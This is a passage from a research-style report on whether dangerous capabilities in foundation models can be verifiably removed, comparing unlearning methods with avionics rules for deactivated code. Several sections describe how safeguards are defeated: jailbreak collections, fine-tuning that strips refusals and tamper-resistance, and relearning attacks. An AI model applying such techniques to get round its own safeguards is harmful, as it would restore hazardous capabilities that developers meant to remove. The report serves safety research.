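# Can unwanted capabilities in foundation models be verifiably deactivated rather than hidden?

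## What it means for a capability to be absent, disabled or hidden

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Because the data is broad, the model also acquires capabilities that nobody asked for. Some are unwanted, and the usual example is knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts, reports that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Researchers disagree about whether a developer can go further and show an outsider that the capability itself no longer works.

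Suppose a model answers no questions about dangerous viruses. The capability may be absent because the model never learned the material. It may be disabled, meaning that the material is still stored but something reliably keeps it out of every answer. Or it may be hidden, so that a reworded question or a few hours of further training would bring it out. Ordinary questions can't distinguish these cases, because the model fails to answer in all three.

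In this report, a *capability* is what a model can do on a type of task when someone seriously tries to elicit it. A capability is *absent* if it is no easier to recover than in a model that never trained on the relevant data. It is *disabled* if it may still be stored in the model, but a demonstrated mechanism keeps it from acting in the deployed configuration. It is *hidden* if it does not show in ordinary tests but someone can recover it with little effort.

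Whether a capability is disabled depends on the setting in which the model runs, so the same weights can change category when they are moved. A filter on a company's servers might disable a capability for everyone who uses the model there. If someone copies the model to a computer without the filter, the capability is no longer disabled and is at best hidden.

### Where a capability sits in a model

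A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with a number, called a *weight*, on each connection between them. To process a text, the network turns it into numbers and passes them through the layers, multiplying by the weights and adding up the results. The weights determine the output, but programmers don't write them by hand as they write the instructions in conventional software. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes on its examples.

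Most of a model's training happens in *pretraining*, when it processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, and it costs far less. Developers use it for many purposes, including *refusal training*, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. *Unlearning* is more ambitious. It changes the weights so that the model loses chosen knowledge or skills and keeps the rest. The developer specifies a *forget set*, the data whose effect should be removed, and a *retain set*, the data on which the model must still perform.

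An engineer who wants to remove a feature from a conventional program can look for the lines of code that implement it. The aviation rules on deactivated code (code that traces to a requirement but by design never runs, or runs only in certain configurations) depend on being able to identify those lines. A foundation model has no such lines for individual capabilities, because the program that runs it is mostly matrix multiplication and executes the same lines whether the user asks for a sonnet or a virology lecture. Whether the model can give the lecture depends on the values of billions of unlabelled weights. In the simplest kind of network, the weights of every layer contribute to every answer, so deleting the ones that matter for virology would damage many of its other capabilities.

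The training data does not provide a clear boundary either. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact or capability may derive from records nobody has identified. A forget set that looks complete can therefore omit documents that contributed to the capability.

### What would tell the cases apart

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models, gives a formal definition that makes a useful starting point. A capability is present in a model $M$ if

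$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\left[m(M; q, p)\right] \geq \tau$$

where $q$ is a question from some range of questions $Q$, $p$ is a prompt from a range of prompts $P$, $m$ scores the model's performance, and $\tau$ is a baseline. The score must stay significantly above the baseline and survive small changes of wording. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

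This works less well for capabilities that someone wants removed. The formula averages over prompts, while an attacker needs only one that works. The line between latent and absent also depends on the kind of effort, not the amount. A model that recovers its virology knowledge after fifty steps of fine-tuning would therefore count as lacking it, just like a model that has to learn the subject from scratch, even though the two are very different to someone worried about weapons.

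Researchers therefore compare the unlearned model with a *reference model*, trained from scratch without the forget set. Xu and colleagues use this comparison to define exact unlearning. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the forget set, $D_r$ everything else, and $A$ the randomized training algorithm. The original model has weights $\theta = A(D)$ and the reference model has weights $\theta_{-f} = A(D_r)$. An unlearning procedure turns $\theta$ into new weights $\theta_u$. Unlearning is exact if $\theta_u$ and $\theta_{-f}$ have the same probability distribution over the randomness in $A$, so it is not enough for the two models to give the same answers to a finite list of prompts.

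Nobody can read off such an equality by inspecting one finished model, so experimenters need a cruder comparison. They can run a *relearning attack*: fine-tune the treated model and the reference model on the same virology texts and watch how fast each one's score rises. If the treated model climbs faster, something was left in it. If the two climb together, that is evidence of absence, at least against this attack. (Absent does not mean unteachable. The reference model will learn virology too, given enough of it.)

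The obvious difficulty is the cost of training the reference model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this at modest scale. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture on 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). They trained some on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so an extra training run just for comparison would be very expensive.

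Showing that a capability is disabled takes a different kind of evidence. The developer has to identify the mechanism that blocks it and give reasons to think that the mechanism holds throughout the deployed configuration. Failed attacks provide some support, but Xu and colleagues stress that a passed test supports a claim only for the routes, conditions and times that the testers covered, and that a certificate requires a proof. Even many failed attacks therefore leave open that a better one will succeed, whereas recovering the capability once with little effort is enough to show that it was hidden.

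Some cases fit none of the terms neatly. For example, a capability might take a month of skilled work to recover, when giving it to the reference model would take two. It isn't absent, because the treated model has a head start, and it's hard to call it hidden when recovery takes that much work. It isn't disabled either, unless the developer can also demonstrate a blocking mechanism.

### WMDP-Bio as a measuring instrument

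Experimenters can't responsibly measure progress by asking models to design weapons, so they test related knowledge instead. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,520 questions on subjects such as the history of bioweapons, methods for reconstructing viruses, and viral vectors, the modified viruses that gene therapy uses to carry genes into cells. One question asks which vector works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. The questions are meant to test knowledge that is closely related to dangerous material, or is a precursor or component of it, without publishing that material.

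Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. Guessing scores 25%. Before unlearning, the open models Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored 65.5% and 76.3%.

Li and colleagues had one way to check whether the public questions are a good stand-in for more hazardous knowledge. They privately gave both models 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The scores were close to those on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track knowledge of more hazardous facts. It is little evidence of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work, and Li and colleagues accept that a high-scoring model may lack the reasoning to use its knowledge.

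Low scores can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. A model that does this could score far above the 25% expected from random guessing while knowing no biology, so a fall from 65% to 46% is hard to interpret. They built two stricter versions of the test. One keeps the 868 questions that three other language models could not answer from the options alone. The other keeps 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately, so the model never sees the options together.

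Asking a model questions cannot establish that knowledge is absent because, as Li and colleagues note, the model may retain knowledge that its outputs do not reveal. They therefore also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations to see whether it could pick out the right answer. A successful probe would show that the information was still present, but an unsuccessful one rules out only information in a form that the probe can read.

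### Who gets to try

How much testing is enough depends on what people can do to the model once it is in use. Someone who can only send prompts, through a chat application or a programming interface, is limited to *input attacks*, which use prompts to bring out a capability. The provider can screen questions and answers, log suspicious activity and fix weaknesses for every user at once. Attackers still get through. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

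Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model. A customer can use this for a *tampering attack*, which tries to bring out a capability by changing the model's weights or internal activations. Because the weights stay on the provider's machines, the provider can still change the model after the customer fine-tunes it. Li and colleagues propose applying unlearning at that point, before anyone uses the model.

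Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain the model, alter its activations as it runs, and remove any filter that came with it. This doesn't require a large laboratory. The heaviest fine-tuning attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their own models used 305 million tokens of text and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. They also report that, in earlier work, several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques. A developer who discovers a problem after release cannot recall the copies. For a model released this way, a mechanism therefore counts as disabling a capability only if it is built into the weights and keeps working when people edit them to undo it.

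This problem also matters for developers of closed models, partly because their weights could be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

The other reason is that open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, are close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the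 average gap since January 2026 at four months.

None of these figures measures biology, and the gap may differ between subjects. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, finds a longer gap for cybersecurity. But if the gap in biology is similar, a capability that a company now guards with filters on its own servers could be available for download within a year, without those filters. The only protection within the model itself would then be whatever developers had done to the weights.

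### Four views of what would be enough

Bengio and colleagues judge that unlearning can make models substantially safer, though it also prevents some beneficial uses of the removed capabilities. They add that unlearning has so far been hard to do robustly.

Researchers draw different conclusions from that record. Li and colleagues hold that further training can remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model, so that the knowledge is no longer there to extract even if an input attack succeeds. Jain and colleagues (2023) hold that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a capability, which leaves the capability easy to revive. Others hold that the developer has to act during training, through *data filtering* or *gradient routing*. Data filtering removes text on a topic before the model can learn from it. Gradient routing steers what the model learns from such text into a marked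 part of the network, which the developer can later remove. The strictest view is that only a mathematical proof covering every possible input would count.

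## How avionics certification shows that unused code cannot run

Aircraft manufacturers already have to answer a simpler form of this question for conventional software. An aircraft's computers often contain functions that must not operate on that aircraft, perhaps because the supplier sells the same computer for several models or reuses a program from an older product. The supplier may leave the unused code in place but must show that it will not run.

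DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in December 2011, contains the rules for showing that unused code cannot run. The equivalent European text is EUROCAE's ED-12C, *Software considerations in airborne systems and equipment certification* (2012). Both cover conventional software, and aviation authorities are working on separate rules for machine learning. The committee that replaced the 1992 edition, DO-178B, wanted to clarify it "without raising the bar" (Pothon, 2012, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*), so most explanations of the older edition still hold.

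DO-178C is an acceptable means of meeting the airworthiness regulations, but not the only one, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the American aviation regulator. A company that chooses to use DO-178C has to follow it in all applicable respects. The European regulator's version, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, matches the American circular as far as practicable.

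### How much evidence, and who accepts it

The amount of evidence required depends on what could happen if the software failed. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft system gives each piece of software a level from A to E. The right-hand column below shows how much of the code's structure the tests must exercise at each level, according to the NASA report *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001).

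| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and the separate effect of every condition |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No structural target, though tests must still cover the high-level requirements |
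| E | No effect on safety | Nothing under DO-178C |

The company seeking approval tests and analyses the software itself. It submits a certification plan, an index of the software's exact contents, and a final summary to the regulator's project office, and it must hand over any underlying records on request. The FAA can choose not to take part in this liaison, and the company may then treat the liaison objectives as met once it has produced the required data. The regulator therefore mostly judges a documented argument and doesn't retest the software.

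### Dead, extraneous and deactivated code

DO-178C classifies unused code by whether it traces to a requirement. *Extraneous code* traces to none, such as an old feature that a programmer left in after the team deleted its requirements and tests. It may still be able to run. *Dead code* is extraneous code that results from a development error and cannot run in any operational configuration, such as a branch that runs only if a number is both below 0 and above 100. *Deactivated code* traces to a requirement, and the developer keeps it on purpose.

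The developer has to remove extraneous code, including dead code, and then work out what the removal affects and which tests to repeat. Source code may stay if analysis shows that the compiler leaves it out of the program that goes on the aircraft, and if procedures keep it out of later builds. Dead code has to be removed because it is evidence that somebody made a mistake, and the belief that it can't run may also be wrong. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion*, a design principle for spacecraft software, treats code "believed to be unreachable" as a residual risk for this reason.

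Developers often get the categories wrong. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, records that DO-178C changed the definition of deactivated code to correct "numerous misconceptions" and added a list of things that people mistake for dead code. One of these is defensive code, which is included on purpose even though it may never run, such as a check for an invalid input that the rest of the program never sends.

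NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* uses looser terms than DO-178C. It treats dead and dormant code as fundamentally the same thing and advises removing it if possible. DO-178C gives the developer more freedom to keep code but requires more work. Pothon explains that the developer must identify deactivated code during planning, describe how its accidental activation will be prevented, and design a protection mechanism. Because this work starts in planning, a team that discovers unexplained code shortly before certification can't just relabel it as deactivated.

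The evidence also depends on whether the code will ever run. Some deactivated code, such as unused functions in a reused library, has no use in any certified product. For this code, the developer must show by analysis and testing that every way it could run by accident has been prevented, isolated or eliminated. Whether the code would work properly matters less. Pothon notes that DO-178C therefore makes it possible to develop the code at a lower software level or verify it less thoroughly, if the developer justifies doing so.

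Other deactivated code runs on some aircraft but not on others. Its requirements are not reduced in this way, because it has to work correctly wherever it is switched on. The developer must define the configuration that activates it, test it fully in that configuration, and show that it stays off in every other one.

### A function enabled by a hardware pin

Suppose a company makes one computer for two aircraft. The larger aircraft has an electric heater that keeps ice off its wings, and the smaller one does not. The wiring on the larger aircraft connects one of the computer's pins to electrical ground, while the wiring on the smaller one leaves that pin open. The software reads the pin and is supposed to run the heater function only when the pin is grounded. Running that function on the smaller aircraft would be dangerous, because the output that controls the heater on the larger aircraft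 controls a fuel pump on the smaller one.

The argument starts with tracing. The company links the requirement for a heater to more detailed software requirements, those to the lines of code that implement them, and the requirements to their tests. The links must work in both directions, so that the company can check that every requirement was implemented and that no code was added without one. One requirement must state that the heater function does not run when the pin is open.

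The company then runs the tests it wrote from the requirements, using normal and abnormal inputs. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that these tests alone can't confirm that the code contains no unintended function. For example, a test written from the heater requirement checks the heater. If a programmer also left in a diagnostic routine that drives the same output, the tests might never run it, because no requirement mentions it.

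To find such code, the company measures *structural coverage*, using a tool that records which parts of the program ran during the requirements-based tests. DO-178C accepts only coverage from requirements-based tests. If engineers wrote tests by looking at the code, they could reach full coverage without learning much, because they would tend to take whatever the code does as correct.

The company must then explain every gap in coverage. If a test is missing, the company writes it. If a requirement is missing, the company adds it and then tests it. If the code is extraneous, the company must remove it. If the code is deactivated, the company can keep it with the evidence described above. In the example, tests in the smaller aircraft's configuration never enter the heater function. The company attributes this gap to the pin, and covers the function by repeating the tests with the pin grounded.

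If the requirements-based tests pass and every piece of code is either covered or explained, the software is much less likely to contain unintended functions. The official commentary on DO-178B, which Hayhurst and colleagues quote, claims only "a greater level of confidence" that there are none.

### Four tests for one decision

Running a line of code once doesn't show that its logic is right. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a program that should act when $x > 1$ *and* $y = 0$. A test with $x = 2$ and $y = 0$ executes the statement, but it would give the same result if the programmer had typed *or* by mistake.

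Level A software must therefore meet a stricter criterion, *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). A decision is a logical expression that is true or false, and its conditions are the simple true-or-false parts that make it up. Under MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

In the example, let $A$ mean that the pin is grounded, $B$ that the crew has switched the heater on, and $C$ that a sensor has detected ice. The heater should run when $A$ and ($B$ or $C$) is true. Four tests are enough:

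| Test | $A$: pin grounded | $B$: crew switch on | $C$: ice detected | Heater should run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | True | False | True | True |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pin, and the outcome changes, so the pin independently affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the crew switch, and tests 3 and 4 for the ice sensor.

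A decision with $n$ independent inputs needs at least $n+1$ tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes $2^n$. The difference is small for the heater, which needs four tests instead of eight. But Hayhurst and colleagues report that two of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions in five Level A avionics units from 1995 had 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 inputs at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years.

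Using fewer tests can leave a fault undetected, as the heater example shows. Suppose the programmer leaves out the brackets and the computer reads the expression as ($A$ and $B$) or $C$. The faulty program still passes all four tests. It also reaches full MC/DC, because each condition still changes the outcome by itself. Yet on the smaller aircraft, with the pin open, it would run the heater function every time the sensor detected ice.

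A different set of four tests would have caught the mistake. If test 2 had used an open pin, the switch off and ice detected, the faulty program would have turned the heater on when it should have stayed off. But a safety argument shouldn't depend on which tests happened to be chosen, so the company should test the negative requirement directly by opening the pin and trying all four combinations of switch and sensor. For a decision this small, it can try all eight combinations of pin, switch and sensor. DO-178C lists exhaustive input testing among its alternative methods, but it is practical only when there are few possible inputs.

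### Showing that the mechanism holds

DO-178B required the design documents to describe how a developer ensures that deactivated code "cannot be enabled in the target computer" (quoted in Johnson's *Software Development*). But Pothon points out that its rules for the design process gave no guidance on this. DO-178C added a section on designing for deactivated code. As part of the design, the developer now has to build a mechanism and show that it works.

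For the heater, engineers would first list the ways the function could run with the pin open. Moisture in the connector could ground the pin. A fault could corrupt the memory that stores the pin's state. Another part of the program could call the heater function directly and skip the check. Someone could install the wrong version of the software.

They could prevent moisture from activating the function by using two pins that must be in opposite states, so that one bad contact can't produce a valid setting. They could also route the heater's power through a relay that exists only on the larger aircraft. The function might still run by mistake, but its effects would be isolated. Or they could eliminate the problem by building a separate version without the heater function, but they would then have to maintain both versions. The company then tests the chosen mechanism by deliberately causing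 faults, such as shorting a pin or corrupting the stored value, and uses analysis for faults it can't reproduce.

Isolation can also rely on *partitioning*, which separates software components so that a fault in one can't disturb another. Under DO-178B, developers were to ensure that partition breaches were "prevented or isolated". Pothon reports that DO-178C made this rule stricter by deleting "or isolated", because the phrase implied that a breach was acceptable. If the fuel pump's safety depends on a partition, developers therefore can't excuse a possible breach by arguing that the damage would probably be small.

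The program that runs also differs from the one engineers read, because a compiler translates the source code into machine instructions and can add instructions of its own. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every statement of some source code might cover 75% or less of the resulting machine-level statements. At Level A, the developer must therefore look for machine code that doesn't trace directly to the source and verify it separately. DO-178C extends this analysis from compilers to other tools that help produce the final program, such as linkers.

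This evidence applies to one configuration. If the company changes the program, the FAA requires it to analyse what the change affects and what it must verify again. Software that mechanics can load on the aircraft needs protection against corruption and partial loading, and a part number that someone can check after loading. The loading function needs its own protection mechanism to prevent it from switching on by accident during flight. Some programs take their settings from separate data files. The developer must either verify these files together with the program or show that the program handles every permitted setting, and then check the files themselves for wrong values and unintended contents.

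A good safety record is no substitute for verification. DO-178C lets developers use a product's service history as evidence under some conditions, but Pothon notes that they have to consider whether part of the code was deactivated during that time. Ten years of uneventful flights on the smaller aircraft would suggest that the pin check works under ordinary conditions, but would provide no evidence about how the heater function behaves once it starts.

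### What formal methods add

Testing covers only some of a program's possible inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how developers can use such proofs, known as *formal methods*, for part of the verification. The FAA recognises DO-333, but developers can use it only together with DO-178C.

One formal method, *sound static analysis*, examines the program without running it and computes, for each point in the code, a range that is certain to include every value the variables could have there. Engineers can set the analysis to assume that the pin is open and that every other input may take any value. If it then finds that no combination of values can lead to the first line of the heater function, the function is unreachable under those assumptions. The analysis would detect the error caused by the missing brackets, because it would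 find a path to the heater through the ice sensor.

The ranges are often wider than necessary, so these tools sometimes warn about events that can't happen. Engineers then have to refine the analysis or investigate the warning by hand. A false warning is usually better than approving a program that can fail.

A proof about source code may not hold for the machine code. *Verified compilation* addresses this with a compiler that has been proved to preserve a program's behavior. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it generates behaves as the source code specifies, so properties that engineers prove about the source also hold for the assembly code. The proof does not cover assembling and linking, which other tools do, so those steps need separate evidence.

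Neither method can establish that the assumptions are true. If moisture has grounded a pin that the analysis assumes is open, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the aircraft. Engineers have to check the wiring and connectors in other ways.

### Ariane 5 and Knight Capital

Two well-documented failures show what can happen when unneeded code stays in a system. Neither involved software covered by DO-178C, but both involved mistakes that its rules are meant to catch.

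The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to a function that aligned the rocket's navigation unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. The function kept running because engineers had designed it for earlier Ariane rockets, where it allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds. Those rockets had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need it, but the engineers kept the software in common with Ariane 4.

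Ariane 5 also gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. The alignment function calculated a value related to that speed and had to convert it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the resulting error shut down the navigation unit. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed the same way 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as if it were flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

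Engineers had looked for this type of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected only four, partly to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

The alignment function ran as its designers intended, so strictly speaking it was not deactivated code, and a tool that looked for unused code would have found nothing wrong. The function did trace to a requirement, but one written for Ariane 4. Coverage measurements might not have helped either, because the faulty line could run many times without the value overflowing. A formal proof that assumed Ariane 4's speeds could also have been valid and still have missed the failure.

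Nobody on the project asked whether the alignment software should be running during flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the reviews had not recognised the possible implications of letting it do so. Its first recommendation, in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, was to switch the software off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software function in flight unless it is needed.

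The other failure involved code that really was out of use. The American brokerage Knight Capital stopped using a trading function, Power Peg, in 2003, but left it on its servers. The code remained "present and callable", according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC. Power Peg split each customer order into smaller ones and used a counter to stop once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg.

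In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers ran the new code. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders.

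In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule on controlling market access risks (SEC, 2013).

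Power Peg looks like extraneous code in the avionics sense because it no longer served a requirement but could still run. DO-178C would have required Knight to remove it, or else to declare it as deactivated code and build a mechanism to keep it off. Knight had only a flag, and it gave that flag a new meaning while the old code was still installed. A reliable check of which version was on each server would also have revealed the problem. The code had been harmless for nine years, but that record did not show what would happen when the configuration changed.

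### The limits of the evidence

Much of the evidence that a regulator accepts under DO-178C is about the development process. The company shows that it wrote, reviewed and traced its requirements, ran the tests and resolved the gaps. There are good reasons to think that this reduces errors, but it doesn't measure the probability that deactivated code will run. Hayhurst and colleagues say that nobody has been able to define objective test measures of software quality, and that the statistical methods that work for physical devices don't apply to software. The heater code with the missing brackets passes all four tests and reaches the highest required level of coverage, yet it contains the fault that the company was trying to exclude.

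Some parts of the argument are much stronger than others. If the company builds the program without the heater function and verifies the finished file, that function is absent and cannot run. A sound analysis can rule out every path to a function, given its assumptions. But engineers can list only the pin failures they know about.

The evidence also concerns accidents and design errors, because the rules on deactivated code address inadvertent execution. Separate aviation standards deal with deliberate interference. A mechanic could ground the heater's pin with a piece of wire, and a programmer with access to the software could delete the check in a few minutes and load the altered version. The aircraft would no longer match its approved configuration, and an inspection might discover the change, but the company never had to show that the change would be difficult to make.

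## The view that a finished model can be trained to lose a capability

An aircraft manufacturer that doesn't trust its pin can rebuild the program without the heater function. The equivalent for a foundation model is retraining from scratch without the forget set. Supporters of unlearning argue that this is usually impractical, and that further training of the finished model can get close enough to the same result for far less money.

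### Why work on a finished model

Developers measure capabilities by testing trained models, so they often discover a dangerous one only after paying for training. Retraining from scratch would mean paying again, and the developer would have to know which documents to leave out. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the removal of weapons-related knowledge but had no retrained model for comparison, because such knowledge is so widespread in training text. One retraining may also not be enough, since new removal requests and safety incidents keep arising while a model is in use.

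The other half of the case is that a provider can control access to a closed model. Most people can only send it prompts, and the provider can change it before anyone uses it. Li and colleagues propose serving an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. This matters because much of the knowledge is useful to defenders as well as attackers. A developer who had filtered the knowledge out of its training data would need to train a second model to offer both versions.

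### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training is the most familiar way to change a finished model's behavior. The developer collects harmful requests $x$ and pairs each with a replacement answer $\tilde{y}$, such as "I can't help with that". In its simplest form, fine-tuning then minimises

$$L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the replacement answer. The loss approaches zero as refusal becomes certain. Other versions show the model two answers and train it to prefer the refusal.

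The model can reach a low loss by recognising a type of request and switching to a refusal. Nothing in the formula pushes the weights that store virology knowledge to change. Refusals are also easy to undo for someone with access to the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can degrade them.

Refusal training supports a weaker claim than unlearning. At best it shows that the model declines requests it classifies as harmful, so an attacker only has to disguise the request. Unlearning is meant to support the claim that the model couldn't give a useful answer even if it complied. Xu and colleagues call the weaker outcome behavioral suppression. They also warn that changing the weights, which refusal training also does, does not by itself establish removal.

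In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors, and then tried to remove 400 of the pairs. Their main score measures how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces. On the 400 questions, the fine-tuned model scored 0.908. A model retrained without them scored 0.381, because a plausible guess shares many words with the correct answer. A model they trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.028, far below the retrained model, so a very low score does not mean that a model behaves as if it had never seen the data.

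### Making the right answer unlikely

The older unlearning methods, which researchers now use mostly as baselines, act on the harmful answer itself. Ordinary training takes small steps that make each training text more probable. *Gradient ascent* takes the opposite steps on the forget set, usually while it continues ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

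Here $y$ is the original answer and $\alpha$ is the weight given to the retain set. Minimising the first term makes the forgotten answers less likely, and minimising the second keeps the retained ones likely.

The first term has no minimum. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simple classifier that the steps hardly shrink even after the model has stopped predicting the forgotten answer, so the weights keep moving. In the paper's language-model tests of gradient ascent without a retain term, performance on other tasks quickly dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish. The retain term limits the damage, but Fang and colleagues point out that the two terms can pull the weights in opposite directions, and adjusting $\alpha$ changes only how strongly each one pulls.

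The gradient-ascent objective also rewards the wrong result. A model that never saw a text can still assign it a fairly high probability, because other texts make it predictable. In one example from Lu and colleagues, a collapsed model that only repeated the word "keen" scored better on this objective than a retrained model that gave a fluent wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, *negative preference optimization* (NPO), slows the process down. It minimises

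$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive number chosen by the developer. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step for each example, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With $\beta = 1$, once an answer has become 100 times less likely the multiplier is about 0.02, and that example almost stops affecting the weights.

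Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, earlier methods did poorly at forgetting 10% of the data, while NPO gave reasonable results when forgetting 50%.

Both methods can lower the probability of the listed answers by changing any weight they are allowed to update. But they penalise particular texts, so a fact may survive in a form that the forget set doesn't contain.

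### Changing what happens inside

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside the WMDP questions, acts partway through the network. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads text $x$. RMU minimises

$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|^2$$

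The vector $u$ points in a random direction, which stays fixed during training, and $c$ sets how far the activations should move along it. When the input is about reconstructing a virus, the activations move towards the same meaningless point regardless of the content, so the later layers receive little usable information. On retain text, the second term keeps the activations where they were before this training.

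The developer chooses which layers to update. These can include layers before the one where RMU measures the activations, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes the usual version as fine-tuning some of the lower layers, which leaves the weights of the later layers unchanged. It also finds that RMU is very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears, the activations become distorted for the rest of the prompt. This is closer to switching the knowledge off than to deleting it, though Li and colleagues could not recover the knowledge with their linear probe or the adversarial prompts they tried.

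*Circuit breaking*, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), also changes activations but doesn't send them to a fixed point. It makes the new activations orthogonal to the old ones, meaning that they lie at right angles. Leaving out the schedule that shifts the weight between its two terms, the objective is

$$L_{\text{CB}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\max\left(0,\ \cos\left(h_\theta(x), h_{\theta_0}(x)\right)\right)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|$$

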